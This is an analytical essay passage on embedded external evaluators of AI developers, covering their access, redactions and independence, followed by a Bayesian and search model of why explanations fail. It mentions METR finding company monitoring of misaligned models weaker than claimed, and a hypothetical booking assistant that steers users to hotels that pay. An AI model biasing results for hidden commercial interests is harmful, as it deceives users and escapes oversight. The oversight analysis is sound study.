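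### Assessors inside the companies

Since autumn 2026, some developers have let outside organisations examine them from within. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The company reasoned that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, but that outsiders can examine the confidential evidence and publish their conclusions.

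The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, describes the terms on which Anthropic gave METR, a third-party evaluator, access to its internal systems. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, details of how its models are built. It cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, and it has the final say on what falls into them. METR may state publicly how much access it actually had.

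OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) reports agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a set scope of work. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Outside reviewers can add to what a company discloses, as METR's recent reports indicate. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. As 春夏冬 reports, METR agreed, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. After seeing confidential examples, METR thought that some risks were higher, and the company's monitoring weaker, than public information suggested.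 Anthropic could have vetoed this review, which METR had begun under older terms, but Anthropic neither vetoed it nor removed anything from it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose these redactions, so readers at least know that they are relying on METR's judgement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what that judgement can contribute. Anthropic said in its public report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but in the private version it said that a speed-up of more than a factor of two was plausible.

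Critics doubt that such assessors are independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, September 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and notes that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

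The October terms removed the veto, which addresses part of this criticism, and METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic is some evidence of independence. METR also takes no payment for the work and no donations from AI companies or their staff, according to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. The worry about staffing is harder to dismiss, since the assessment of research speed took about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, but bank supervisors have legal powers and METR has access only because Anthropic allows it.

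Other arrangements have weaker safeguards. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the company itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

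### What a user can conclude from an assessment

A favourable report is useful only if the assessor would probably have found and reported a serious fault. In a hypothetical example, a user thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a system has such a fault. An assessor who never raises false alarms then reports no fault. If the assessor would report 60 per cent of such faults, the chance of a fault falls to about 4 per cent (0.04 ÷ 0.94). If the assessor would report only 10 per cent of them, it falls only to about 9 per cent (0.09 ÷ 0.99). The two reports could be worded identically, so the user needs to know what access the assessor had, what it tested and what the company removed from the report.

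Trust based on a thorough assessment, like trust based on a certificate, can be warranted only for what the assessor examined, at the time of the examination. METR's October conclusion that the risk was low concerned the models Anthropic had in July. It rested mainly on those models' limited capabilities, a reason that will become weaker as capabilities grow. Someone who read only the conclusion might wrongly infer that the safeguards had proved effective.

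METR's reports also concern catastrophic risks, not the everyday interests of a traveller. To look for a bias towards hotels that pay, an auditor would need the developer's commercial contracts and booking records, which are customer data and so excluded by Anthropic's agreement with METR. The auditor would also have to test the whole product. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face has warned that an evaluator who tests only a model may miss the effect of the software around it. For example, if a search tool gives the model a list that ranks a hotel higher because it paid, the booking would be biased even if the model chose fairly from that list.

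METR's access is therefore mild evidence of the developer's good faith, because letting critics in and allowing them to publish puts its reputation at some risk. But the access gives the traveller no evidence that her hotel was the best one available.

### Trust where explanation runs out

Outside assessment is especially important if some outputs cannot be explained to the people who depend on them. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) argues that this will often happen, and that trust must then replace explanation.

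One way to model explanation is as a search. The explainer knows a set of connected concepts and wants to convey one that the listener lacks. The explainer must find a concept they both know and build a path from it to the new one. For example, a doctor may understand a program that combines many decision trees if an engineer compares it to seeking second opinions. But if the engineer starts with the mathematics, their conversation may end before the engineer thinks of the comparison.

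If the explainer knows *N* concepts, shares *K* of them with the listener and tries them in random order, then

average number of attempts needed = *N* ÷ (*K* + 1)

An explainer that knows 300 concepts and shares nine of them with the listener needs 30 attempts on average to explain something, or 100 if they share only two. If the number of shared concepts stays the same, an explainer that knows more needs more attempts.

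Each attempt takes time, and each failure suggests that the two have less in common than they expected. Suppose that a successful explanation would be worth ten minutes of the doctor's time, each attempt takes four minutes, and she considers every possible amount of shared knowledge equally likely. The first attempt has a one in two chance of success, so it is worth five minutes and she listens. If it fails, the second has a one in three chance and is worth only 3.3 minutes, so she stops, even if they share half of the concepts. The explanation then fails even though both have behaved sensibly and honestly.

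The model shows that explanation can fail without anyone being at fault. Whether failure is as common as Truong and colleagues suggest depends on their assumptions. They make the search easier than it really is by letting any concept lead directly to any other. But they also make it harder by having concepts tried at random. A good teacher asks what the listener already knows, and a language model can do the same in seconds.

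Truong and colleagues also write that machines have no incentive to withhold information. The hotel example contradicts this if users count the developer's incentives, as they should. The mathematical result still holds, since explanation can only become harder when someone wants it to fail. But the case for responding with trust is weaker, because a user who gets no satisfactory explanation can't tell whether the assistant was unable to give one or its developer preferred that it didn't.

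When an explanation fails, users sometimes have options beyond the two that Truong and colleagues describe, rejecting a valuable output or accepting it on trust. They can check the answer, as the Siemens workers did, or limit the possible loss, for instance by booking a refundable room. Users most need trust when an output is hard to explain, check and reverse, as with some medical treatments, but even then their need does not make the system trustworthy.

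Truong and colleagues accept much of this. They call trust an inferior substitute for explanation, because someone who accepts a conclusion without understanding it cannot adapt it to new circumstances. They also warn that people may come to trust language models because of convincing but spurious explanations, and will then ask for fewer real ones. They recommend independent verification and a record of reliability in each field, like the record that leads people to trust calculators.

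A record of this kind is a good basis for competence trust but a weaker one for alignment trust, because it includes only the failures that somebody notices. Anyone can check a calculator's sums, and its maker gains nothing from a wrong answer. But a booking assistant could favour the hotels that paid and still have a million satisfied customers, because the bias could go unnoticed unless someone compared its bookings with the payments.
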